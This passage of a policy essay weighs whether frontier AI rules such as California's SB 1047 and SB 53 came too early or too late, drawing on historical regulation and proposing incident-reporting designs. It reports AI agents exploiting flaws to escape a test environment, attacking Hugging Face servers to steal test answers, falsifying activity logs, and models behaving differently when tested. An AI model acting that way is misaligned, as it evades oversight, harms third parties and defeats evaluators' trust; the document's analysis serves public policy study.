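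California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report certain safety incidents to the state and protects employees who reveal serious dangers. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety plan. Late amendments weakened the law. One cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a voluntary system of independent safety assessments from January 2027, according to Sen. McNerney's office.

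New York's RAISE Act was still unsigned when MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state laws, compared it with California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while SB 53 gives them 15 days.

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to The Signal's *Newsom signs order requiring AI companies to prevent misuse* (2026). His administration then agreed the accord of 29 September 2026 with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Under dates set in December, the companies are to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls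 by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

### SB 1047 and the four reference points

SB 1047 would have covered models whose training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost more than $100 million. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general. The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from an attack on infrastructure.

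The bill was early if timing is measured from the first harm. No frontier model had caused a critical harm when Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and none appears to have done so since. Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to him that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The first publicly reported cyberattack by AI agents acting on their own came 22 months after the veto.

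The bill was not early when measured from the first credible warning. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed a statement calling AI an extinction risk. The signatories had the relevant knowledge, but their one-sentence statement gave no reasons that officials could check.

A more specific warning came on 12 September 2024, while Newsom was deciding. OpenAI published test results for a model called o1. In one cybersecurity test the target computer had failed to start, and the model found a badly configured control interface on the machine running the test and used it to get the answer anyway. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test to steal its answers, so the earlier episode now looks like an early sign. It stood out less at the time, because it filled a few paragraphs of a long document and OpenAI called the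 behaviour benign, while noting that it had elements of power-seeking.

When the bill came, frontier AI was not too entrenched to regulate. A handful of companies train frontier models and replace them within a year or two, much as owners soon replaced western steamboats, so a new safety duty can soon cover most models in use. The exception is models that developers publish for anyone to download, because nobody can recall the copies. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, told Mission Local that "the genie is out of the bottle" with such models. Any rule about publishing them therefore becomes less useful with each release.

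The regulator's ability suggests instead that SB 1047 came early. California had no office that could check a frontier developer's work, and the bill would have created one, the Board of Frontier Models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom commissioned after the veto, found that AI evaluation still lacked a rigorous science. Europe's late standards suggest that SB 1047's auditors would also have had little agreed practice to follow at first. The bill might have helped such practice develop sooner by creating demand for it, as Congress hoped to do for boilers when it paid the Franklin Institute.

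### How quickly the thresholds aged

The case that SB 1047 came too early depends largely on its two thresholds, one for computing and one for cost. Lindsey, in *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, explains that they matched in 2024, when 10<sup>26</sup> operations cost roughly $100 million or more, but that falling prices were bound to bring that cost below $100 million. A model had to exceed both thresholds, so the law would gradually have stopped covering models that used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations but cost less than $100 million.

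The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, projected in 2024 that the price of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would fall from about $155 million that year to $31 million in 2029. At a steady rate of decline, the price would have fallen below $100 million during 2025, and from then on the cost threshold would have decided which models the law covered. By 2029, $100 million would buy about 3.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so the smallest covered model would take more than three times as many operations to train as the one lawmakers had in mind. Anthropic's Claude 3.7, released in early 2025, reportedly cost only a few tens of millions of dollars to train, on just under 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

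The bill's provision for updates would not have solved this. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing threshold but not lowered the cost threshold, so it could have exempted more models but could not have extended the law to cheaper ones. An earlier draft had covered any model likely to perform as well as one above the computing threshold. Lindsey recounts that legislators removed that clause after technology companies protested. The clause would have stayed useful for longer, although developers would have had to predict a model's performance before training it.

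In his veto message, Newsom identified a related weakness, that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones. A count of training operations also leaves out part of the o1 model's improvement, which came from doing more computing each time it answered a question.

These faults would have mattered least for the bill's main targets. Frontier companies have kept spending more, so their newest models would almost certainly still exceed both thresholds. The faults also have more to do with the bill's content than its timing, because a fixed dollar figure written in 2026 would go out of date too. They are a good reason to let an agency adjust every threshold, but they would justify waiting only if the technology seemed likely to settle soon, and nothing suggests that it will.

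### What the veto cost

The main evidence that the veto was a mistake comes from the summer of 2026. During an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks without supervision) exploited a software flaw to reach the internet. About 1,200 of them found a shared message board, and 700 joined an attack on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Mission Local, they did this to steal the test's answers, and they faked parts of their activity logs.

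At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's emergency services office said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered it. His view is reasonable, because the bill's definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested, provided that this demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. Developers would have had 72 hours to report such an incident. OpenAI's lawyers could have replied that agents cheating on a test did not raise the risk of mass casualties, and no court will rule on that question.

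It is much more doubtful that the bill would have prevented the attack. It prohibited certain risky uses of a model but exempted training and reasonable evaluation, and the agents escaped during an evaluation. The shutdown ability it required would have helped only if someone had used it, and OpenAI could presumably already switch off agents on its own machines. The company had noticed irregular activity in May, before the attack on Hugging Face.

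Prevention would have required at least five things: the law surviving court challenges, the models falling within it, OpenAI's safety plan covering internal tests, an auditor finding the weakness, and OpenAI fixing it in time. If each had a 70% chance, the chance of all five would have been 17%. A compulsory report would have required only the first two and a ruling that the attack counted as an incident, which gives a 34% chance. The 70% is a guess, but with any similar figure, the bill would have been much more likely to inform the state than to stop the agents.

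That information would have been useful. OpenAI allowed two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, but they could examine only 18 days of activity and agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or its response. An official inquiry with legal powers would not have had to accept those terms.

A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy "by about two years". The delay varies by duty.

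| Duty | Under SB 1047 | What happened instead |
|---|---|---|
| Written safety plan | January 2025 | January 2026, under SB 53 |
| Incident reports | January 2025 | January 2026, under SB 53, for a narrower set of incidents |
| Ability to shut models down | January 2025 | No law yet; state officials proposed emergency shutdown powers in November 2026 |
| Yearly outside audit | January 2026 | No law yet; companies promised to hire auditors by the end of 2026 |

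So the veto delayed safety plans by one year, and it delayed audits and shutdown duties for longer. The table is based on SB 1047 taking effect on schedule, though companies might well have sued.

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it after the attack, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that Newsom told officials on 18 September to recommend ways of requiring outside evaluators, a "kill switch" and wider incident reports. The resulting plan would also let the state cap the use of AI to design its successors (Newsroom America, *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards*, 2026). By early December none of these proposals had become law, though *With Becerra in the wings* (Wolffe, 2026) reports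 that Newsom planned an order to speed up new rules before the legislature had passed them.

These changes of mind are weak evidence that the veto was wrong when Newsom made it, since everyone concerned now knows about the attack. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, say they do not regret opposing it. Khanna still thinks the federal government should do the regulating.

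### The case that the rules came too early

People who call AI rules premature can point out that lawmakers have repeatedly relied on technical assumptions that soon proved wrong. In 2021 the European Commission assumed that each AI system had a specific use. In 2024 California's legislators assumed that a model's training cost indicated how dangerous it was. In 2025 they wrote SB 53 to cover some kinds of dangerous behaviour only if they occurred outside a test, and within a year the most serious known incident began during a test.

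The EU's postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, so companies that had prepared on time had paid for compliance up to 16 months before they needed it. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the AI Act overregulates and that the amendment only bought time. Critics of SB 1047 feared that large companies could absorb the costs but startups could not, and that fear of lawsuits would stop developers from sharing their models. On the view that such rules come too early, lawmakers should rely on general law until they know what they are regulating, because an early mistake may last as long as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has.

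This argument is strong against detailed duties such as Europe's high-risk rules, which need technical standards that did not exist. It is weaker against a duty to report incidents or let in an auditor, which depends on very few assumptions about how models work. The concern about startups does not apply well to the California laws. A cosponsor of SB 53 told Fortune (2025) that the law covers only companies whose training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The European case shows that lawmakers can revise AI rules within two years, whereas revising the rules on GM crops has proved much harder.

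### The case that the rules came too late

Bommasani and colleagues make the best argument for acting early, although they take no position on any particular bill. They argue that early choices about a technology's design and governance create lasting "path dependencies" that constrain later choices, citing the foundations of the internet as an example. They also say lawmakers should not wait for observed harm, because simulations, historical comparison and deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave are evidence too. They warn that some harms may be irreversible.

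Those who call the rules overdue can also argue that complying costs little. Written plans, incident reports and a yearly audit are minor expenses for companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on one model, so even a small chance of danger justifies requiring them. These duties also produce the evidence that opponents of early rules say is missing. Waiting for evidence makes sense only if someone is gathering it, and until 2026 no US law required developers to report a dangerous incident. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law, compares the matter to national security, where officials plan before an attack.

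The events so far support the claim about missing knowledge better than the claim about path dependency. Two years after the veto, stricter rules had become easier to propose, and the largest companies were asking for some of them. But that may be luck. The attack on Hugging Face alarmed people enough to change minds but did little lasting damage, and nobody can count on the first serious incident being like that.

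### The case that nobody can judge yet

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, New York's law has not taken effect, and the Commission gained its power to fine frontier developers only in August. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee of California's Assembly, said that month that it was "unclear" whether any company was complying with SB 53. An evaluator would have almost no cases to compare, because the same few companies fall under the European, Californian and federal arrangements at once. If their safety improves, nobody will know which arrangement caused it. If a company changes its tests worldwide to comply with the European rules, places without any rules will benefit too, and the European rules will seem to have had no effect.

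How well a law is enforced may also matter more than when it was passed. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Office has 145 staff, of whom 38 work on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites an outside report that recommended at least 160 staff just to supervise general-purpose models. If the office achieves little, critics may blame the law's timing for a problem caused by too few inspectors, as with the first steamboat act.

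This caution is justified on whether the rules have made anyone safer, but not on every question. It is already clear that Europe set its high-risk deadlines before the standards were ready, and that California set its reporting threshold too high to catch an incident that its own legislators wanted to hear about. Officials also still have to decide, since waiting is a choice, and critics can judge that choice by what is known today. Critics could judge it more easily if officials had written down their forecasts beforehand.

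Much of the disagreement comes from people having different rules in mind. The complaint that regulation came too early fits detailed product rules and fixed thresholds, while the complaint that it came too late fits reporting and outside inspection, so both can be true of the same government.

### Which historical comparisons hold

Parson lists artificial intelligence among the loosely defined technologies that are hard to govern, and the term covers everything from spam filters to chatbots. Frontier AI is a narrower category. Only a few companies can pay for the largest training runs, so regulators have few sites to watch, as they did with nuclear power and early gene splicing. The comparison becomes weaker when a developer publishes a model, or when cheaper computing lets many others match it.

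AI changes faster than the earlier technologies, which is the most obvious difference between them. Fourteen years passed between the two main steamboat acts, and engines changed little in that time. Europe's standards bodies took more than three years to publish one AI standard, while developers moved from chatbots to hundreds of agents working at once. Parson's advice to adopt controls early and adjust them is harder to follow for AI because officials must adjust them more often. But faster change also shortens the wait for evidence. Asbestos diseases took 10 to 40 years to appear, whereas an incident tested the reasoning behind the veto of SB 1047 in less than two years.

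Recombinant DNA is a poor model for voluntary restraint in AI because AI companies have more at stake commercially. The scientists who paused in 1974 mostly worked in universities, depended on public grants and lost some months of research. AI companies compete for customers and investors, and the Trump administration wants to stay ahead of China. A company that pauses alone may fall behind its competitors, and no public funder can stop the work by withholding a grant. Asbestos and social media are closer comparisons, since firms profited from the products suspected of harm. However, officials can revise the September 2026 accord without a new statute, as they could the early NIH guidelines.

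Expertise is concentrated, as it was in 1975, but molecular biologists published their results, and any competent laboratory could repeat them. Much of what people know about frontier models belongs to the companies that make them, as the limits on METR and Redwood show. Officials cannot see much of the relevant evidence, just as legislators could not before Instagram's internal research leaked. This is a good argument for compulsory access, whatever one thinks of other rules.

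The tests that reassured biologists, such as feeding mice bacteria that carried a tumour virus's DNA, do not transfer well to AI. Unlike a virus, some AI models can tell when they are being tested and behave differently, so a good result is weaker evidence of safety. A test can also cause the harm it was meant to detect, as happened at OpenAI.

The lesson of nanotechnology applies best to frontier AI. The number of operations used to train a model, like particle size, is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. Nanotube regulation improved when toxicologists identified which tubes behaved like asbestos, and AI regulation will probably improve similarly as evaluators learn which abilities and failures matter.

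These comparisons all rely on a few cases that are famous because something went wrong. Lindsey, for example, concludes from the steamboat acts, the American food laws of 1906 and the Red Flag Acts that regulation works only with technical expertise, central oversight and a way to adapt. That is sensible advice, but a few such cases cannot show how often rules with those features fail or rules without them succeed.

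### Harms that nobody would be left to record

The largest fear about frontier AI is that people will permanently lose control of it, and perhaps that most people will die as a result. Past cases offer almost no guidance about such an event, because a society survived each of them. Congress could try again after boilers exploded, and governments could restrict the gases that thinned the ozone layer. Parson counts regulation that catches up as a success only where the delay causes no irreversible loss, and nearly all the cases that he and others study meet that condition.

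The gap comes from logic as well as missing data. Imagine 1,000 societies that each adopt ten new technologies. If none of the technologies can destroy a society, all 1,000 survive. If each has a 10% chance of doing so, about 350 survive. In both cases, historians in every surviving society look back on ten technologies and no destruction. Survivors would therefore see a clean record however great the danger had been. Some philosophers call this gap the anthropic shadow, while others reply that survival is still some evidence of safety, because it was less likely in the dangerous case. Even if they are right, surviving a few dozen technologies over two centuries could not rule out a 1% chance of ruin from the next.

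The lack of precedent does not automatically make early rules right. In the earlier 20-year example, waiting led to a loss of 102 if the danger was real. If that loss were 10,000 instead, a repealable rule would be worth adopting once the probability that the danger was real reached about one in 2,000, and a permanent one at one in 500. If the rule removed only a tenth of the danger, the threshold for the repealable version would rise to about one in 200. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities for a new technology with any confidence, so whether an early rule is justified depends almost entirely on a guess.

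The same arithmetic would have supported strict rules against the self-copying machines of the grey goo scare, which the British academies dismissed for lack of evidence that anyone could build them. It is fair to ask similarly of AI whether there is evidence of the steps by which the feared catastrophe would happen. There is now some evidence for loss of control, since agents have left a test environment, coordinated with one another and falsified their logs. This evidence covers only the early steps, and we can infer little from it about whether agents could resist people determined to stop them.

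Irreversibility also affects how regulation can be judged afterward. If governments adopt strict rules and nothing terrible happens, people can argue for decades that the rules were unnecessary, and some of them may be right. If governments wait and the worst happens, there may be nobody left to conclude that they acted too late. The historical record can therefore include false alarms about extinction, but not a case where people ignored a warning and extinction followed.

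## What to record now so that timing can be judged later

People will eventually argue about whether the rules for a dangerous technology came in time. Past arguments have often stalled because nobody had recorded the facts that would have settled them. Some of those facts, such as officials' honest estimate of a risk, could not be recovered later. Governments can still record such facts for technologies whose effects are unknown.

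### Collingridge's remedy

Collingridge's answer to his dilemma was to stop relying on predictions and prefer decisions that are easy to correct. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, quotes his definition, which is that a decision is easy to correct if people would discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake's costs would be small and soon undone. Collingridge thought one could judge this from the technology itself, without knowing what harm it might do. His warning signs were long lead times, very large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure. For example, a decision to build many small power stations is easier to correct than a decision to build a few huge ones.

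Genus and Stirling argue that later writers have neglected Collingridge's remedy for his dilemma. Scholars of "responsible innovation", who want to bring public values into research early, usually cite the dilemma and then look for better foresight. Those who mention the remedy often reduce it to watching for errors, leaving out his advice to keep several technical options open, choose systems that tolerate mistakes, and be wary of experts with ties to an established technology.

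Croy objects that making a technology easy to correct costs money, and that nobody can tell at the outset how much correctability is worth paying for. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring car exhaust, because nobody knew that it would matter. A less flexible solution may also be better when a problem is urgent. Croy therefore recommends developing some easily corrected options rather than requiring every technology to be easy to correct. Genus and Stirling similarly concede that climate change may require faster and larger changes than Collingridge's step-by-step approach allows.

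His remedy applies to rules as well as technologies, but it works only if someone notices the mistake. Five kinds of record would help with that, and each would have made an earlier dispute easier to settle.

| What to record | Dispute it would have helped to settle |
|---|---|
| Dated forecasts of harm and cost, with probabilities | Whether the swine flu vaccination of 1976 was reasonable, since officials refused to put a number on the risk |
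| Triggers stated in advance | How late Europe was in labelling long carbon nanotubes, since nobody had agreed what evidence should start the clock |
| Baseline measurements and incident reports | How many lives the 1852 steamboat act saved, since the earlier death counts came from newspapers and the later ones from inspectors |
| Staggered starting dates | Whether Australia's social media ban changed what teenagers do, since every state started on the same day |
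| Fixed review or expiry dates | Whether Europe's rules on GM crops outlasted the reasons for them |

### Forecasts with dates and probabilities

In 2022, 169 specialists and "superforecasters" (people with excellent forecasting records) put probabilities on questions about AI, climate, war and disease. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The specialists had given this an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Anyone who says officials in 2022 should have seen such progress coming has to explain why these forecasters did not.

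Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. The specialists' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, but the actual price was $7.50. Forecasts of a rule's cost are also worth recording. Researchers could compare predicted and actual costs for the 25 American rules described earlier only because someone had written the predictions down.

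In the tournament, accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks, so a good short-term record does not show whose long-term fears are sound. Rare disasters are also hard to use as a test. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached certain abilities in biology. Five years without such an epidemic would be about 98.5% likely at the lower rate and 93% likely at the higher one, so it would be only weak evidence for the lower rate.

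Forecasters can get round this by also predicting events that happen sooner. In 2025 the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether AI helps people with laboratory work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters predicted the result better than biosecurity or virology experts did. Most forecasters then slightly lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak in 2028. They also said that the risk would double if a later trial found a fivefold improvement from AI. A legislature could act on a forecast like that without waiting for an outbreak.

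### Triggers stated in advance

Switzerland taxes the carbon dioxide from heating oil and gas, and the government wrote the conditions for raising the tax into law beforehand. The *Ordinance of 30 November 2012 for the Reduction of CO2 Emissions* (2012) required the tax to rise to 120 francs a tonne in 2022 if emissions in 2020 exceeded 67% of their 1990 level. Emissions were 69% of that level, so the tax rose from 96 francs, as Le News' *Swiss CO2 taxes to rise in 2022* (2021) reported. Swiss voters had rejected a new climate law weeks before, according to Enerdata, but the increase needed no new vote.

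This trigger worked because it specified a number, a date and a consequence, and because a federal office published the number. But the government added the 2020 threshold to the ordinance in November 2020, too late for most people to change how they heated their homes. The law also capped the tax at 120 francs, so the same trigger could not raise it again.

American law on private spaceflight has a weaker trigger, which allows the regulator to act but does not oblige it to. Congress has barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from regulating the safety of people on board, except in response to a serious injury, a death or a dangerous near miss. In 2014 a Virgin Galactic spacecraft crashed on a test flight and killed a crew member. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety*, this is the only event that has met the condition,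 and the FAA issued no new rules afterwards. The accident investigators had not recommended any, so the FAA may have been right not to.

AI companies have also adopted triggers, called if-then commitments. For example, a company may commit to tightening security and monitoring a model's use if the model can meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that in 2025 several developers announced that new models had set off early-warning alerts, or that they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. These commitments are easier to game than the Swiss tax, since the company usually chooses the test, runs it and decides what the result means. A regulator could reduce the problem by having outsiders run the tests and counting "we cannot rule it out" as meeting the condition.

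### Baselines and incident reports

On 1 December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks before, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines. In 1976 NASA began collecting confidential reports of such near misses from pilots and controllers, because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the FAA, which could punish them. Together, the near miss and the crash are unusually good evidence that a reporting system came late, because they show both the missed warning and the harm that followed.

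A count of incidents means little without a count of the chances for one to happen. Congressional Research Service analysts found one catastrophic failure in 36 private suborbital flights. NASA requires spacecraft that carry its astronauts to have at most a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew. Even a craft that just met this standard would have about a 1 in 8 chance of a fatal accident in 36 flights, so the record can't yet show whether private spacecraft are much more dangerous than that.

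Reports also tend to increase when a reporting rule begins, because people who used to stay silent are now required to report. A critic who compares the years before and after could conclude that the rule made things worse. To prevent this, officials need to measure the earlier years in the same way, which usually means asking firms to search their old records before the rule starts.

### Staggered starts

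In 2005 the US Securities and Exchange Commission tested whether it still needed a 1938 rule restricting short selling, the sale of borrowed shares in the hope that their price will fall. It ranked about 3,000 companies by trading volume and suspended the rule for every third one. Economists compared the two groups and found that the rule made little difference to prices or volatility. In 2007 the commission abolished the rule for all shares.

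A financial crisis followed the next year, and in 2010 the commission adopted a narrower restriction that applies only after a share has fallen 10% in a day. The experiment had produced good evidence about ordinary markets but could not show what would happen in a panic.

Regulators can stagger the start of a new rule in the same way, by region or by company, and a shortage of inspectors may force them to do so anyway. Some people then go without protection for longer, which is easier to defend when officials doubt that the rule will help than when they expect it to save lives. The method also fails if firms change their behaviour everywhere as soon as the first region starts.

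### Review and expiry dates

American presidents since Jimmy Carter have repeatedly told agencies to re-examine old rules. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for evidence that agencies had done so. They found 32 reported initiatives, of which only five both gathered new evidence and used it to reconsider rules. Six others were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any of those reviews had happened. The highway safety agency studied the effects of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case where a study had led it to change a rule.

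The best of the five concerns air pollution. Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency to review its limits for six common pollutants every five years. Outside scientists check the agency's summary of the evidence before officials decide on the limit. The agency has often missed the deadline, and several reviews began only after opponents sued. But the reviews changed many limits, making some stricter and others looser. They also changed what the agency measured. It first counted all airborne particles, then only those under 10 micrometres across, and later those under 2.5, as studies showed that smaller particles did more harm. Congress later gave the agency more money than it had requested to study these particles, and the resulting ten-year research programme was meant to inform future reviews.

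An expiry date forces a decision, but legislators can postpone it. The American ban on spaceflight safety rules was due to end in 2012, and Congress has extended it several times, most recently to January 2028. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* recounts that in 2023 an independent RAND Corporation review recommended letting the ban end, and the FAA said that it and the industry were ready. An industry committee replied in 2025 that there was no urgent need for change. The FAA had published indicators of readiness but admitted that they lacked "specific and measurable metrics", so neither side could prove its case.

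Expiry dates can also weaken compliance, because people have less reason to invest in complying with a rule they expect to be temporary. Suppose a filter costs a factory 10, and the fine for not having one is 3 a year. If the owner expects the rule to last five years, the fines would total 15, so the filter is cheaper. If the owner expects the rule to lapse after three years, the fines would total only 9, so the owner will pay them instead. Legislators can reduce this problem by setting a date for review but not for expiry, as Congress did for air pollution.

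### A reporting duty for frontier AI

Suppose a legislature requires the six largest developers of frontier AI, from January 2028, to report any incident in which a model gains unauthorised access, evades monitoring or falsifies a record. The requirement covers internal tests, which California's present law does not. Complying costs each company $2 million a year, or $60 million for all six over five years.

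| When | What officials log |
|---|---|
| Before the vote | Forecasts by company staff, critics and independent forecasters of the duty's cost and of the chance that it will prevent a serious loss |
| Before the start | Incidents from the previous three years, taken from company records, and the hours that AI agents worked |
| During the five years | Each incident, its cause, the date of the fix, any other company that used the report, the hours agents worked, and random checks of company records |
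| If the trigger is met | The date on which the same fault caused incidents at two companies, after which outside audits become compulsory within six months |
| After five years | A public review by people who did not write the law |

Three companies, drawn by lot, could start a year before the other three. The comparison would be weak, because even if the duty had no effect, there would be a 1 in 20 chance that all three early starters fixed faults faster than all three late ones. Records of individual faults would be more useful, and officials could write down beforehand how they will interpret them.

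| Finding after five years | Verdict on the date |
|---|---|
| A company had recorded a fault before 2028 that later caused a serious incident at another company | Late |
| Reports from the first two years led other companies to fix faults, and the old records contain no missed warning | Timely |
| No report helped anyone until officials rewrote the definition of an incident in the third year | Early by about two years, at a cost of $24 million |
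| Random checks confirm that there were no incidents at all | Early in hindsight, though perhaps still reasonable |
| Random checks find many incidents that companies had hidden | None, because the fault lies in enforcement |

The fourth finding would be stronger evidence than the absence of harm usually is, because a duty to report does little to prevent the first incident and so the preparedness paradox hardly applies.

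Reviewers can use the forecasts to judge the legislators' decision separately from its outcome. If independent forecasters gave the duty a 10% chance of preventing a $1 billion loss, its expected benefit was $100 million against a cost of $60 million, so passing it was reasonable even if no incident followed. If they gave it a 3% chance, the expected benefit was only $30 million, and passing it was unwise even if a disaster followed.

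Companies might still define incidents narrowly or avoid looking for them, so the plan includes random checks. Officials should also be able to change the definition. Bommasani and colleagues recommend letting lawmakers replace a measure that no longer works, as well as adjust its value. They add that existing regulators could act on some of what the reports reveal without new powers over AI.

A log doesn't help if the first serious incident causes irreversible harm. The trigger in this example therefore depends on recurring faults, including those that do no damage, rather than the number of victims. Legislators who expect little or no warning before an irreversible harm have a reason to require safeguards from the start.
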